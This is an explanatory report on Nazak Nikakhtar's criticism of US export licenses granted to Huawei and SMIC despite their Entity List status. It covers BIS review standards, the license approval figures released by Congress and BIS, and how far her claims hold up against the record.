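# Nazak Nikakhtar's criticism of US export licenses for Huawei and SMIC

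## The Entity List, Huawei and SMIC, and Nikakhtar's role at Commerce

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade lawyer who in 2019 carried out the duties of head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and has since become one of its critics. BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the US government judges a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send a listed party the items its listing covers. The list includes Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker.

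Nikakhtar complains that BIS put these companies on the Entity List and then kept licensing sales to them. House Republicans released the figures behind the complaint, which show tens of billions of dollars in approvals. How badly this reflects on BIS depends on which standard it had undertaken to apply to each company's licenses, and who chose that standard. For much of the period, the strictest standard covered only part of the trade.

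### How a license works

The application comes from the seller. A firm that wants to ship to Huawei files with BIS and waits for an answer.

Nikakhtar (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, told a House subcommittee that only about 0.7% of US exports to China need a license. The requirement falls mainly on controlled items, which BIS lists by technical specification on its Commerce Control List. Everything else under US export jurisdiction is classed as EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). EAR99 goods are mostly ordinary commercial products, and Nikakhtar gives tables and chairs as an example, but she points out that the class also includes new technologies that BIS has not yet controlled.

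Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, explains that sellers to the companies newly added to the Entity List need a license even for EAR99 items. The same requirement applies to sales to Huawei, so a license to supply either company may cover an advanced component or an ordinary item.

Four departments review the application: Commerce (through BIS), Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the case can go to the Operating Committee and then to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which BIS's assistant secretary for export administration leads. Nikakhtar told the subcommittee that this official can override the other departments' votes. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, by contrast described licensing as an interagency process carried out with Defense, State and Energy, according to a transcript from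 Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Spars Over China Export Controls*. Both descriptions can be true, since the other departments see the applications but BIS has more power when they object.

After its review, BIS may approve the license, generally with conditions on how the buyer uses the item and where it may go next. It may also deny the license or return the application without action (RWA), which is neither an approval nor a denial. BIS can legitimately return an application because the paperwork contains a mistake or the sale doesn't need a license. But Nikakhtar alleges that licensing officers have sometimes returned applications to avoid a fight between departments, and that some exporters then held their shipments while others went ahead because they hadn't been denied a license. After an approved shipment, US officials can carry out an end-use check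 to see whether the buyer is using the item as the license allows.

The review standard, which BIS writes into each company's entry on the list, influences the decision. Under a presumption of denial, the departments are expected to refuse a license unless the applicant overcomes that presumption, which Faegre Drinker says requires a strong case that the sale will not harm US national security. Under case-by-case review, the departments judge each application on its facts, with no expected outcome. Neither standard is a ban, and Estevez told Congress that the list is "not a blanket embargo", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America transcript.

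The head of BIS shares control over these standards with an End-User Review Committee, whose members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs a majority to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry, so an entry appears hard to loosen or tighten.

BIS also lists companies name by name. An affiliate, meaning a company tied to a listed one by ownership or control but not itself named, can fall outside the restriction. Hull (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, counted this among the list's weaknesses, because a company can change its name or address without much trouble. (Cordell Hull ran BIS after Nikakhtar and comes back into the story below.)

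### Huawei: a strict standard, later relaxed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to the Entity List on May 16, 2019, largely on grounds related to Iran. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged the company with 13 counts, including sending US goods, technology and financial services to Iran without a license. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also named 68 related Huawei companies in 26 destinations, because BIS reasoned that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. For all of them, BIS required a license for every item under US export jurisdiction and set "a license review policy of presumption of denial".

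Before the listing appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, BIS prepared a second rule that slightly eased the restrictions. This temporary general license allowed certain dealings without requiring companies to apply for each one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). It did not change the review standard for anything outside its scope. In August 2019, BIS added another 46 Huawei companies to the Entity List and applied the same presumption of denial to them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

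President Trump promised Xi Jinping in June 2019 that the US would allow some sales to Huawei. According to Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019), companies had filed more than 130 applications by the end of August and had received no responses. The first approvals came in November 2019. BIS had not changed the presumption of denial by then, so those early licenses were exceptions to it.

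The published standard changed in 2020, as BIS tried to tighten its controls on Huawei. Suppliers had found that they could keep selling chips to Huawei by making them outside the United States. In two rules published on May 19 and August 20, BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Hull explains that the two rules together limited Huawei's access to chips made with American design software or chipmaking machines, regardless of where the factory was.

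The August rule relaxed the licensing policy for Huawei, as Dorsey & Whitney's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) describes. A "presumption of denial" now applied only to items capable of supporting 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. Items "only capable of supporting 4G or older" technology got "case-by-case" review. (The quoted phrases are from the law firm's summary, not the regulation.) So in a single year, BIS extended its Huawei licensing to far more of the world's chips and made licenses easier to get for a good part of the items it covered.

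That was still the policy two and a half years later. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on February 28, 2023, Estevez said that a licensing rule from the previous administration still stood for Huawei. Bloomberg's *US Reviews Existing Huawei Export Licenses as Crackdown Deepens* (2023) quotes him as saying that the rule "allows things below 5G, below cloud level, to go". He added that all of this was under assessment. Dorsey & Whitney's summary does not mention the cloud limit, and the limit may reflect how officials applied the policy in practice.

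Estevez was right that the Biden administration had inherited the policy. But by the date of the hearing, the administration had been in office for more than two years and had left the policy in place, so having inherited it was a weaker excuse for keeping it.

### SMIC: a split standard from the first day

SMIC was never under a full presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it and ten related companies to the Entity List on December 18, 2020, and published the rule four days later. BIS justified the listing by citing China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry serves the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the Chinese military industry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

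Most of the 77 parties in that batch got a presumption of denial for everything. SMIC did not. Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China* quotes the entry: the presumption covers only items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes". The entry defines those nodes as 10 nanometers and below, and it includes extreme ultraviolet technology, the light source for printing the finest chip patterns. All other items get case-by-case review. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.)

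How SMIC license applications are reviewed depends heavily on the phrase "uniquely required". Many chipmaking machines work for several generations of chip. On a natural reading, a machine that can help make both 14-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips is not uniquely required for the smaller size, so an application to sell it to SMIC goes to case-by-case review.

Commerce officials defended the 10-nanometer limit on the day SMIC was listed. One official told reporters that SMIC was then producing mostly older chips and could not reach 10 nanometers without American tools. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) quotes the official calling the limit "a forward-looking technology redline". The limit makes sense as a way to hold SMIC at its existing level. It fits less well with BIS's stated concern that the chips would go to military customers,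 since armed forces use older chips too.

In October 2022 the Biden administration issued new controls on semiconductor manufacturing in China, and Estevez told the February 2023 hearing that these now also applied to SMIC.

### Who was in charge

Nikakhtar had more experience in trade law than in export controls when she took on the BIS work in 2019. She joined Commerce in 2002 as an analyst at BIS, then moved to the department's International Trade Administration, where in 2004 she helped set up an office for trade cases involving China and other non-market economies. She then spent some years in private practice. In March 2018 the Senate confirmed her as assistant secretary for industry and analysis, a post in the International Trade Administration, and she kept that title when she took on the BIS work. She left government in 2021 and became a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, where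 by 2023 she chaired the national security practice.

At BIS, Nikakhtar was "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the under secretary, meaning she did the work of the vacant post without holding it. No source gives an exact starting day. ExecutiveGov's *Nazak Nikakhtar Steps Down From Role as Acting Undersecretary of Industry, Security* puts it in February 2019, and FreightWaves, a freight news site, puts it in early March. Nikakhtar told senators on June 5 that she had been at the bureau for three and a half months, which suggests she started around February 20. She gave up the duties on August 29, 2019. President Trump had nominated her for the post itself in April, but two senators were withholding their support until they received a report on car imports that she had worked on.

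Hull says he was acting under secretary from 2019 to 2020 but doesn't give more exact dates. An undated staff listing from the Bureau of Industry and Security also names him in that role. Going by the years he gives, the 2020 policy changes happened during his tenure.

| Date | Policy | Leading BIS |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2019 | Huawei listing, presumption of denial for all items | Nikakhtar |
| May 2019 | Temporary general license for Huawei | Nikakhtar |
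| August 2019 | Listing of 46 more Huawei companies, same presumption | Nikakhtar |
| November 2019 | First Huawei approvals | Probably Hull; Nikakhtar had left |
| May and August 2020 | Wider foreign direct product rule; case-by-case review for Huawei items below 5G | Hull |
| December 18, 2020 | SMIC listing, presumption of denial only for items unique to 10 nanometers and below | Hull |
| October 2022 | New controls on chip manufacturing in China, covering SMIC | Estevez |

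Everything in the table before October 2022 happened under President Trump. Nikakhtar led the bureau when it wrote the strict Huawei standard and left before either relaxation. But it is hard to credit her personally with the strictness, because a committee of several departments votes on listings. The lack of response to those 130 applications could have been deliberate policy or an inability to decide. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that internal divisions may have hamstrung Nikakhtar, whom Reuters described as known for being a China hawk.

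The Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Thomas Peter Feddo, Nazak Nikakhtar, Ian Paul Steff* (2019) records what Nikakhtar said at the time. Senators of both parties had watched the president reverse a penalty on ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, and several Democrats feared that he would trade away Huawei's listing in a tariff deal. When Chris Van Hollen of Maryland pressed her on this, Nikakhtar replied that "my singular focus is national security". She later wrote that any change to Huawei's status would have to address the concerns behind the listing, unless those concerns were "no longer applicable".

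Nikakhtar was more guarded about specifics. When Mark Warner of Virginia asked whether any area warranted a more relaxed policy, she answered that the temporary general license gave American companies time to adjust and that BIS was still considering its scope, with input from those companies and others. She did not name any area where she wanted the policy loosened or tightened.

One of Nikakhtar's written answers from 2019 differs considerably in emphasis from her later views. Asked how she would keep new controls from hurting American firms, she wrote that innovation grows out of global competition and the revenue that companies reinvest, and that "U.S. companies cannot afford to take any step backwards". Four years later, she told the House subcommittee that selling technology to adversaries to pay for innovation at home was flawed thinking that had been failing for decades. The two positions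 do not flatly contradict each other, because the 2019 answer also backed controls against adversaries and was about export controls in general, not Huawei. A nominee answering for an administration also has less freedom than a lawyer in private practice.

Nikakhtar is not known to have commented publicly in 2019 or 2020 on the review standard she later criticized. She was still an assistant secretary at Commerce in 2020, when BIS relaxed the standard for Huawei and wrote the split one for SMIC.

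## What the released license figures show

Until October 2021, the public knew little about how BIS was applying these review standards, because license records are confidential by law. BIS can show them to the congressional committees that oversee it, and a committee can publish them if it decides this is in the national interest.

On November 9, 2020, Michael McCaul of Texas, then the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked BIS for licensing data on every Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS responded in May 2021 with data on only Huawei and SMIC, according to *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (McCaul, 2023). The committee voted to publish that data on October 21, 2021. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes McCaul as calling for "more transparency and stricter enforcement".

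By 2023 McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On February 28 its members agreed to disclose license totals from early 2022 for all listed Chinese companies, but not the names of applicants, the items or the license numbers. The committee's transcript, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), records that the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, did not oppose the disclosure but feared it could mislead people. He had asked BIS for an explanatory note to go with it. McCaul announced the main figures that day and released the detailed counts on March 3.

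BIS published the 2024 figures itself while answering another request from the committee, and said it wanted to add context. The committee also received data that BIS did not publish, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

| Released | By whom, and why | Coverage | Applications | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
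| October 2021 | House committee, at McCaul's request, to press for stricter controls | Huawei, November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021 | 169 | 113 ($61 billion) | 2 denied, 48 returned |
| October 2021 | Same | SMIC, same dates | 206 | 188 ($42 billion) | 1 denied, 17 returned |
| February and March 2023 | House committee under McCaul, as oversight of BIS | All listed Chinese companies, January 3 to March 31, 2022 | 242 | 192 (over $23 billion); 115 included controlled items | 19 denied, 31 returned |
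| July 2024 | BIS, to answer the committee and add context | All listed Chinese companies, 2018 to 2023 | 3,934 | 2,641 ($335 billion) | 1,293 denied, revoked or returned ($545 billion) |

The 2024 figures cover the same months as the earlier ones, so the rows can't be added together.

### Approval rates

The approval rate depends heavily on whether one counts applications that BIS returned without action. For Huawei, BIS approved 113 of 169 applications, or 67%. Without the returned applications, the rate is 113 of 115, or 98%.

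The listed outcomes for Huawei's applications add up to 163, six fewer than the total of 169. *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, gives an approval rate of 69.3% (113 of 163) but calculates the share of returned applications from 169. It does not explain the difference. The other six applications may have been pending, or someone may have miscounted. BIS said in 2024 that its staff had compiled such data largely by hand, using a system designed in 2006.

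| Data | Approved, as a share of all applications | Approved, as a share of those approved or denied | Denied, as a share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020–21 | 67% | 98% | 1.2% |
| SMIC, 2020–21 | 91% | 99% | 0.5% |
| All listed Chinese companies, early 2022 | 79% | 91% | 7.9% |
| All listed Chinese companies, 2018–23 | 67% | Unknown | Unknown |

Neither way of counting is fully right, because applications are returned for several reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* gives official reasons that include missing paperwork, sales that need no license, and applicants who asked for the application back or stopped answering. Foley Hoag suspects that some applicants asked for their applications back after meeting opposition from BIS, which would make those returns effectively refusals.

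BIS returned license applications for Huawei worth $29.8 billion, more than 500 times the value of those it denied ($57 million). If returns count as refusals, BIS blocked about a third of the proposed Huawei trade by value, but if they are ignored, it blocked almost none.

For 2018 to 2023, BIS approved 67% of applications by number but only 38% by value ($335 billion out of $880 billion). The average approved application was worth about $127 million, and the average for the rest was about $422 million. BIS can therefore accurately say that it withheld approval from most of the trade exporters proposed, while its critics can accurately say that it approved most applications. Because BIS combined denials, revocations and returns in a single total, nobody can use this release to calculate an approval rate that excludes returns.

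The share by value has its own weaknesses. If an exporter refiles a returned application and BIS approves it, the same sale may be counted as both returned and approved. A few very large applications can also skew the result. But returns probably don't fully explain the low share. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers license applications for all of China, not only listed companies. In fiscal year 2021, BIS denied more of these by value than it approved. CSET suggested that BIS may have been approving many small applications while denying a few large ones.

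In 2021 alone, BIS received 1,751 of the six-year total of 3,934 applications and approved $222 billion, two-thirds of the approved value for the whole period. In 2018, before it listed Huawei, it received five applications.

### The rates quoted in Congress

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), McCaul objected that BIS had denied only 8% of license applications for listed Chinese companies in early 2022. The figure is correct, since BIS denied 19 of 242 applications (7.9%). BIS approved 79% and returned the rest, but a listener could easily assume that it approved the other 92%. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* cites McCaul's statement as an example of presenting incomplete information.

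The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* states that BIS denied less than 1% of licenses for Huawei and SMIC. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, repeated the claim when he chaired the May 2023 hearing at which Nikakhtar testified. The claim is correct for the two companies combined, since BIS denied 3 of 375 applications, or 0.8%, but the rate for Huawei alone was slightly above 1%. The claim also leaves out the 65 applications that BIS returned.

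Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, had a weaker basis for his 98% figure. Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans* records Perry asking Nikakhtar whether BIS was faithfully applying the presumption of denial "when it approves 98% of license applications". That matches Huawei's approval rate when returned applications are excluded, but Perry may have drawn on Mast's opening remark that BIS denies 2% of the licenses that exports require. BIS's approval rate for applications involving listed Chinese companies was lower, at 79% in early 2022 and 67% over the six years.

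A bigger problem with Perry's question is that Huawei and SMIC faced a presumption of denial for only some items, so a high overall approval rate doesn't show that BIS ignored its own standard. Testing that requires knowing which approved items fell under the presumption. The 2021 data comes closest to showing this. Of Huawei's 113 approvals, 80 were for non-sensitive goods that needed a license only because Huawei was on the list, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Herald, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. The other 33 were for more sensitive items, some of which could have supported 5G, but the released figures don't show which of them fell under the presumption. The 2022 data doesn't show this either, because it mixes companies under a full presumption of denial with companies under looser standards.

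In her written testimony, Nikakhtar mostly used other figures, taken from BIS's annual reports, which cover licenses for all destinations. Between 2017 and 2021, BIS denied 0.8% to 1.7% of applications a year and approved about 85%. She added that BIS approved "well over 90%" of licenses for China. That is roughly right if returned applications are excluded. CSET calculated an average of 92% for 2018 to 2022 on that basis, but 73% with returns included. The omission is awkward for Nikakhtar because she regards returns as a way for officials to avoid hard decisions.

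The $61 billion and $42 billion (usually rounded down to $60 billion and $40 billion), the $23 billion and the 8% were all the lawmakers' figures. Nikakhtar answered Perry's question by saying how many listed companies had case-by-case review, and did not endorse his 98%. When an interviewer raised the $335 billion in 2024, she called it a perfect example of what was wrong and said that case-by-case review has historically led to approval rates above 90%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024). The released figures fit that claim for SMIC, but fit it for Huawei only if returned applications are excluded.

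### BIS's cautions

The Bureau of Industry and Security objected to people drawing conclusions from each release. It gave its reasons in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) and more fully in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, which contains the 2024 figures.

The dollar values are exporters' estimates of how much they will ship over the life of a license, generally four years, not actual sales. BIS says that exporters don't fully use a substantial number of licenses, and in 2021 the Commerce Department put the share of licenses used at around half. Spread evenly over four years, Huawei's $61 billion comes to about $15 billion a year, before any allowance for unused licenses and without counting licenses that BIS granted in other months. So McCaul was wrong to write of "$40 billion worth of exports to SMIC" in a letter that the House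 Foreign Affairs Committee published as *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC Is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, because BIS had only approved licenses for up to that amount.

BIS also argues that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, because its licensing policies are public. Meeks made the same point at the February 2023 hearing. CSET adds that applying is expensive and that the average application took 79 days in fiscal year 2022. It compares BIS with the State Department office that licenses arms exports, which denied only 0.7% of applications in fiscal year 2021. This self-selection is a good reason not to treat a low denial rate as proof of laxity. Still, exporters can't have predicted the outcomes very well, since a third of the applications for listed Chinese companies, and well over half by value, ended without a valid license.

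In some approved transactions, the listed company was only an intermediary and would not use the goods. BIS requires a license for those sales too, but it has never said what share of the total they make up, so there is no way to subtract them.

Foreign-made goods also raised the totals. When BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in August 2020, it began to license mass-market products that it had never regulated before, and the value of applications rose steeply. The rule can also require a license for goods that Huawei will never receive. BIS gives the example of an American company selling test equipment to a foreign manufacturer. The company has to apply for a license if it knows that the manufacturer will use the equipment to make products for Huawei. The wider rule explains much of why the 2021 total was so large, and it means that total approvals can rise because a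 rule became stricter.

BIS is less convincing when it describes the goods as low-technology. Its examples of items approved for Huawei include exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets, but it doesn't give their share of the $335 billion. According to Foley Hoag, BIS acknowledged in its notes to the 2021 data that semiconductors made up nearly half of the items in the two least sensitive categories. In early 2022, 115 of the 192 approvals (60%) included controlled items, although BIS described the licenses as primarily for EAR99 and other items of little security concern. Both statements can be true, because the Commerce Control List includes items with fairly light controls and one application can cover several items. But "low-technology" is BIS's judgment, and outsiders can't check it using the released totals.

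### What Nikakhtar wanted BIS to disclose

Nikakhtar also thinks BIS's statistics are poor, but for different reasons. She testified that the agency's annual reports to Congress were too aggregated to show whether licensing policy was working. They don't show how many recipients in countries of concern got licensed items, or whether those recipients were state-owned, tied to the military or on the Entity List. They also don't fully break down the items. The same complaint applies to the figures on listed companies, and BIS's defenders partly agree with her on this. Meeks objected to the 2023 disclosure because totals reveal nothing about the transactions behind them.

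BIS warns that the dollar values in the license figures overstate trade, but Nikakhtar says they tend to be too low. An exporter, she says, can assign a tiny value to a controlled item bundled with something that needs no license. Her example is controlled software declared at $1 inside a gaming computer.

The 2021 data may include an application with a token value. BIS denied two Huawei applications worth $57,408,002 in total and one SMIC application worth $57,408,000. Most likely, one application named both companies and the other Huawei application declared a value of $2. BIS's warning probably matters more for the overall totals, since unused licenses can be worth billions, while Nikakhtar's point matters more for any single sensitive item, whose price is a poor guide to its military use. She advised Congress to look instead at the number of licenses and at how critical the technology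 was.

If officials returned some applications to avoid disputes, as Nikakhtar alleges, that would also distort the statistics, because contested cases would not be counted as denials. None of the official reasons on the committee's data sheet covers such returns. But Nikakhtar gave no estimate of how often this happened, and one can't be calculated from the released counts. She asked BIS to explain in each annual report why it returned applications.

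She also wanted BIS to break down its past and future reports by type of item and to include general information about the recipients, without revealing business secrets. She wanted BIS officials to work with applicants on more accurate values, and she wanted the oversight committees to regularly receive confidential data from the Automated Export System, the government database in which US exporters record their shipments. Each entry in the database lists the recipient, the item, its value and any license number.

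That last proposal would partly address BIS's main objection to the dollar figures, because Congress could compare what exporters shipped with what BIS had licensed. It would also cover exports that need no license, but it would probably miss many of the foreign-made goods in the Huawei totals, since those may never pass through the United States.

Congress has since required some of this detail through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025. It requires a yearly report to two congressional committees on license applications for companies that are on the Entity List or a related military list and located in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Each report must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item, and give the value and BIS's decision, according to Export Compliance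 Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). The first report was due in August 2026.

The law firm Akin Gump's note *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that Congress could already request the information that BIS must now send every year without being asked. McCaul first asked for data on every listed Chinese company in November 2020, but BIS did not produce figures covering more than a few months until July 2024.

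## Nikakhtar's argument that case-by-case review defeats the Entity List

Nikakhtar's main complaint is about the review standard itself. In her answer to Perry in May 2023, she didn't accuse the bureau of breaking its own rules, but said that most listed Chinese companies didn't face a presumption of denial in the first place. She set out the argument in written and spoken testimony on May 11, 2023, and returned to it in July 2024 in an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China. It goes like this:

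1. The government lists a company because it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy.
2. Under case-by-case review, BIS treats applications to supply that company as it would treat applications to supply an unlisted Chinese buyer.
3. BIS approves more than 90% of the applications it reviews this way.
4. So listing a company and then giving it case-by-case review changes very little.

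Case-by-case review, she told Perry, "essentially removes them from the entity list", according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America transcript.

The approval rate in this argument is doubtful, as the Huawei figures showed. It is also unclear which rate she gave in the 2024 interview. Export Compliance Daily reported 90%, but ChinaTalk's published transcript has "99% plus".

A bigger problem is that Nikakhtar understates the difference between listed and unlisted buyers. She told Perry that the two were the same "minus a little bit of details", but an unlisted Chinese company can buy most American goods without a license, whereas Huawei and SMIC need one even for office chairs. Listing therefore subjects trade that BIS would otherwise never see to delays, conditions and possible refusal.

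Huawei's results show that its listing had large effects. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. The company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and hoped to sell only 30 million in 2023. Throughout 2021 and 2022, BIS reviewed licenses for Huawei's older-technology items case by case.

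Still, the damage was worst in smartphones, where Huawei lost access to 5G chips, and BIS had kept the presumption of denial for 5G. That fits Nikakhtar's view that the strict standard is what makes a listing effective. Her argument is also much stronger for controlled items than for ordinary goods. An unlisted Chinese buyer often needs a license for a controlled item anyway, so a listing with case-by-case review adds little.

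### Why she distrusts case-by-case review

Case-by-case review only works if officials can find out who will use an item and for what, and Nikakhtar argues that in China they can't. She says Chinese security laws compel companies to evade US export controls and divert technology to the military. American officials are poorly placed to catch these companies because the Chinese government closely controls end-use checks in China, which last only a few hours. She points out that the same government lets another part of the Commerce Department carry out full audits for trade cases.

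Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon export-control official, made a related point at the hearing. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023), he said that BIS approves applications unless it has specific signs of diversion, and that evidence of diversion is "extremely difficult to obtain". If he and Nikakhtar are right, the government bears a burden of proof that it can rarely meet. A presumption of denial would move that burden to the exporter. This reasoning depends on how often Chinese buyers divert licensed goods, which Nikakhtar did not estimate, rather than on any approval rate.

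Nikakhtar objects to funding American research through sales to China because of China's subsidies. She says they far exceed anything an American company could earn there, so the trade helps China more. In the 2024 interview she added that chip subsidies in the US and allied countries had given equipment makers other places to sell.

But Nikakhtar relies on much the same revenue argument elsewhere in her written testimony. She says that older kinds of chips bring in about 95% of the industry's revenue, and she wants the US to stay strong in that market because the money "directly funds" research on advanced chips. Since she accepts that revenue matters, her claim has to be that sales to China do more harm than their revenue does good. That probably varies a good deal by product, and is more plausible for chipmaking machines than for touchscreens.

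Finally, she blames the officials who review the applications. She told the subcommittee that Commerce was split between enforcement officials, who take a harder line on security, and "pro-business" licensing officials, who needed "a complete culture shift". In the interview she attributed this to heavy lobbying by industry and to two decades in which career officials learned that their job was to promote exports.

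Kevin Wolf, who oversaw licensing at BIS under President Obama, testified alongside her and disagreed. In his written testimony (2023), Wolf says BIS can't issue a license unless Defense, State and Energy agree or choose not to escalate the case. Of 41,446 applications in fiscal year 2021, departments took 568 to the Operating Committee and 80 to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. He says each department has one vote on the advisory committee, which seems to conflict with Nikakhtar's statement that the BIS official in charge can override the others.

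If BIS's staff disagreed sharply with the Pentagon's, more than 1.4% of cases would probably reach the Operating Committee. But officials who expect to lose may not bother to object. Wolf also has a record to defend, since he held his post during the Obama-era reforms that Nikakhtar blames for loosening controls.

A simpler explanation for the approvals is that BIS staff were following the rules. CSIS notes that the department trains its reviewers to apply the letter of the law, even where the wording serves the policy's goal poorly. Wolf likewise argued that people who dislike a license should usually criticize the written policy, not the officials who applied it. He and Nikakhtar are closer on this than they sounded at the hearing, because her central demand is to rewrite the policy.

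### The 81 percent claim

Nikakhtar told Perry that the list had about 473 Chinese companies, counting affiliates, and that 81% of them, or about 383, had case-by-case review. In her written testimony for the same hearing, she counted 586 Chinese entities, also with affiliates. She didn't give the 81% figure there, and wrote only that "hundreds" of listed entities, including Chinese and Russian ones, had case-by-case review. She didn't explain why the two totals differ.

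Her claim doesn't hold even with the larger total. If 383 of 586 entities had case-by-case review, that would still be 65%, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2024, in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, that most listed parties face a presumption of denial, and it described Huawei and SMIC as exceptions. Nikakhtar's law firm, Wiley, gave clients similar advice in *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, writing that license applications for listed parties face a presumption or policy of denial "for the most part".

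The Entity List is also evidence against her argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a review standard for each name on the list, along with the dates on which it changed the entry. Of the Chinese entries listed alphabetically from Anvik Technologies to Beijing SenseTime in the May 2024 version, 37 were last changed before the hearing.

| Review standard | Entries |
|---|---|
| Presumption of denial for all items | 27 |
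| Policy of denial for all items except food and medicine | 2 |
| Case-by-case review for some items, presumption of denial for the rest | 4 |
| Presumption of approval for EAR99 items, case-by-case review for controlled items | 1 |
| Standard set by separate rules on nuclear or missile activities | 3 |

One of the 27 is a Huawei company, Beijing Huawei Digital Technologies. Its entry reads "presumption of denial" even though BIS had relaxed its Huawei policy in 2020, so the printed standard can be stricter than the one BIS applies. Counting that company and every entry in the other four rows as case-by-case still gives only 11 of 37, or 30%. These 37 entries are not a random sample, and SMIC's companies fall elsewhere in the alphabet, but the rest of the list would have to look very different for 81% to be right.

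Mixed review standards explain some of the gap. Nikakhtar named Forensic Genomics International, part of the Chinese genetics group BGI, as a company with case-by-case review. BIS had added it two months earlier, in the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023). The notice sets case-by-case review for eight categories of controlled items, some related EAR99 goods, and items needed to detect or treat infectious disease, and a presumption of denial for everything else. So Nikakhtar seems to have counted a company as case-by-case if any of its items were, but the sample has too few such entries to get near 81%.

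Someone may also have reversed the figure, though this is only a guess. In the sample, 29 of 37 entries (78%) carry a presumption or policy of denial, which is close to 81%.

Nikakhtar had a stronger case against BIS's treatment of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, because it is odd to list part of such a company and then presume approval for any exports to it. But she overstated this too. She wrote that AVIC had a "presumption of approval" and so was better off on the list than off it. One AVIC research institute in the sample does have that presumption, but only for EAR99 items, which an unlisted buyer could usually get without a license. Another AVIC institute, which BIS listed in December 2022, has a full presumption of denial.

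The 81% claim is probably wrong, but Nikakhtar's argument doesn't depend on it. The exceptions include Huawei and SMIC, and BIS says that adding these two companies drove a substantial part of the rise in license applications. Most of the trade that matters can still get through if the rule is strict for hundreds of small firms but loose for these two large ones.

### The case for approving some sales

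BIS says that the Entity List is "not an embargo" and that an export sometimes serves US interests better than a refusal. It points out that since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider whether a buyer could get a similar item from a foreign source. If the buyer could, refusing the sale may cost an American company money without depriving the Chinese buyer of anything.

The best example of case-by-case review is Sichuan University, where it applies to all items. BIS approved parts for treating tumors, hepatitis and HIV at the university's hospital. Nikakhtar wants a presumption of denial for every listed entity, which would make it much harder for exporters to win approval for sales like these. She sees no reason to let any American goods go to such entities, and says there can be no compromise on national security.

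But a presumption of denial isn't an embargo either, so BIS's point is a better reply to people who want a complete ban than to Nikakhtar. The argument about foreign suppliers also depends on the product. BIS says Chinese buyers can easily get tablet touchscreens from Chinese and other foreign companies. The same was not true of the machines for making advanced chips. According to CSIS, every factory in the world making 7-nanometer chips in 2023 relied on controlled US technology.

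Wolf objected that if the United States refuses a sale and its allies don't, a foreign competitor gets the income and can spend it on out-innovating the American company. Foreign customers also have a reason to design American parts out of their products. He didn't oppose all unilateral controls, but said they become ineffective and counterproductive over time.

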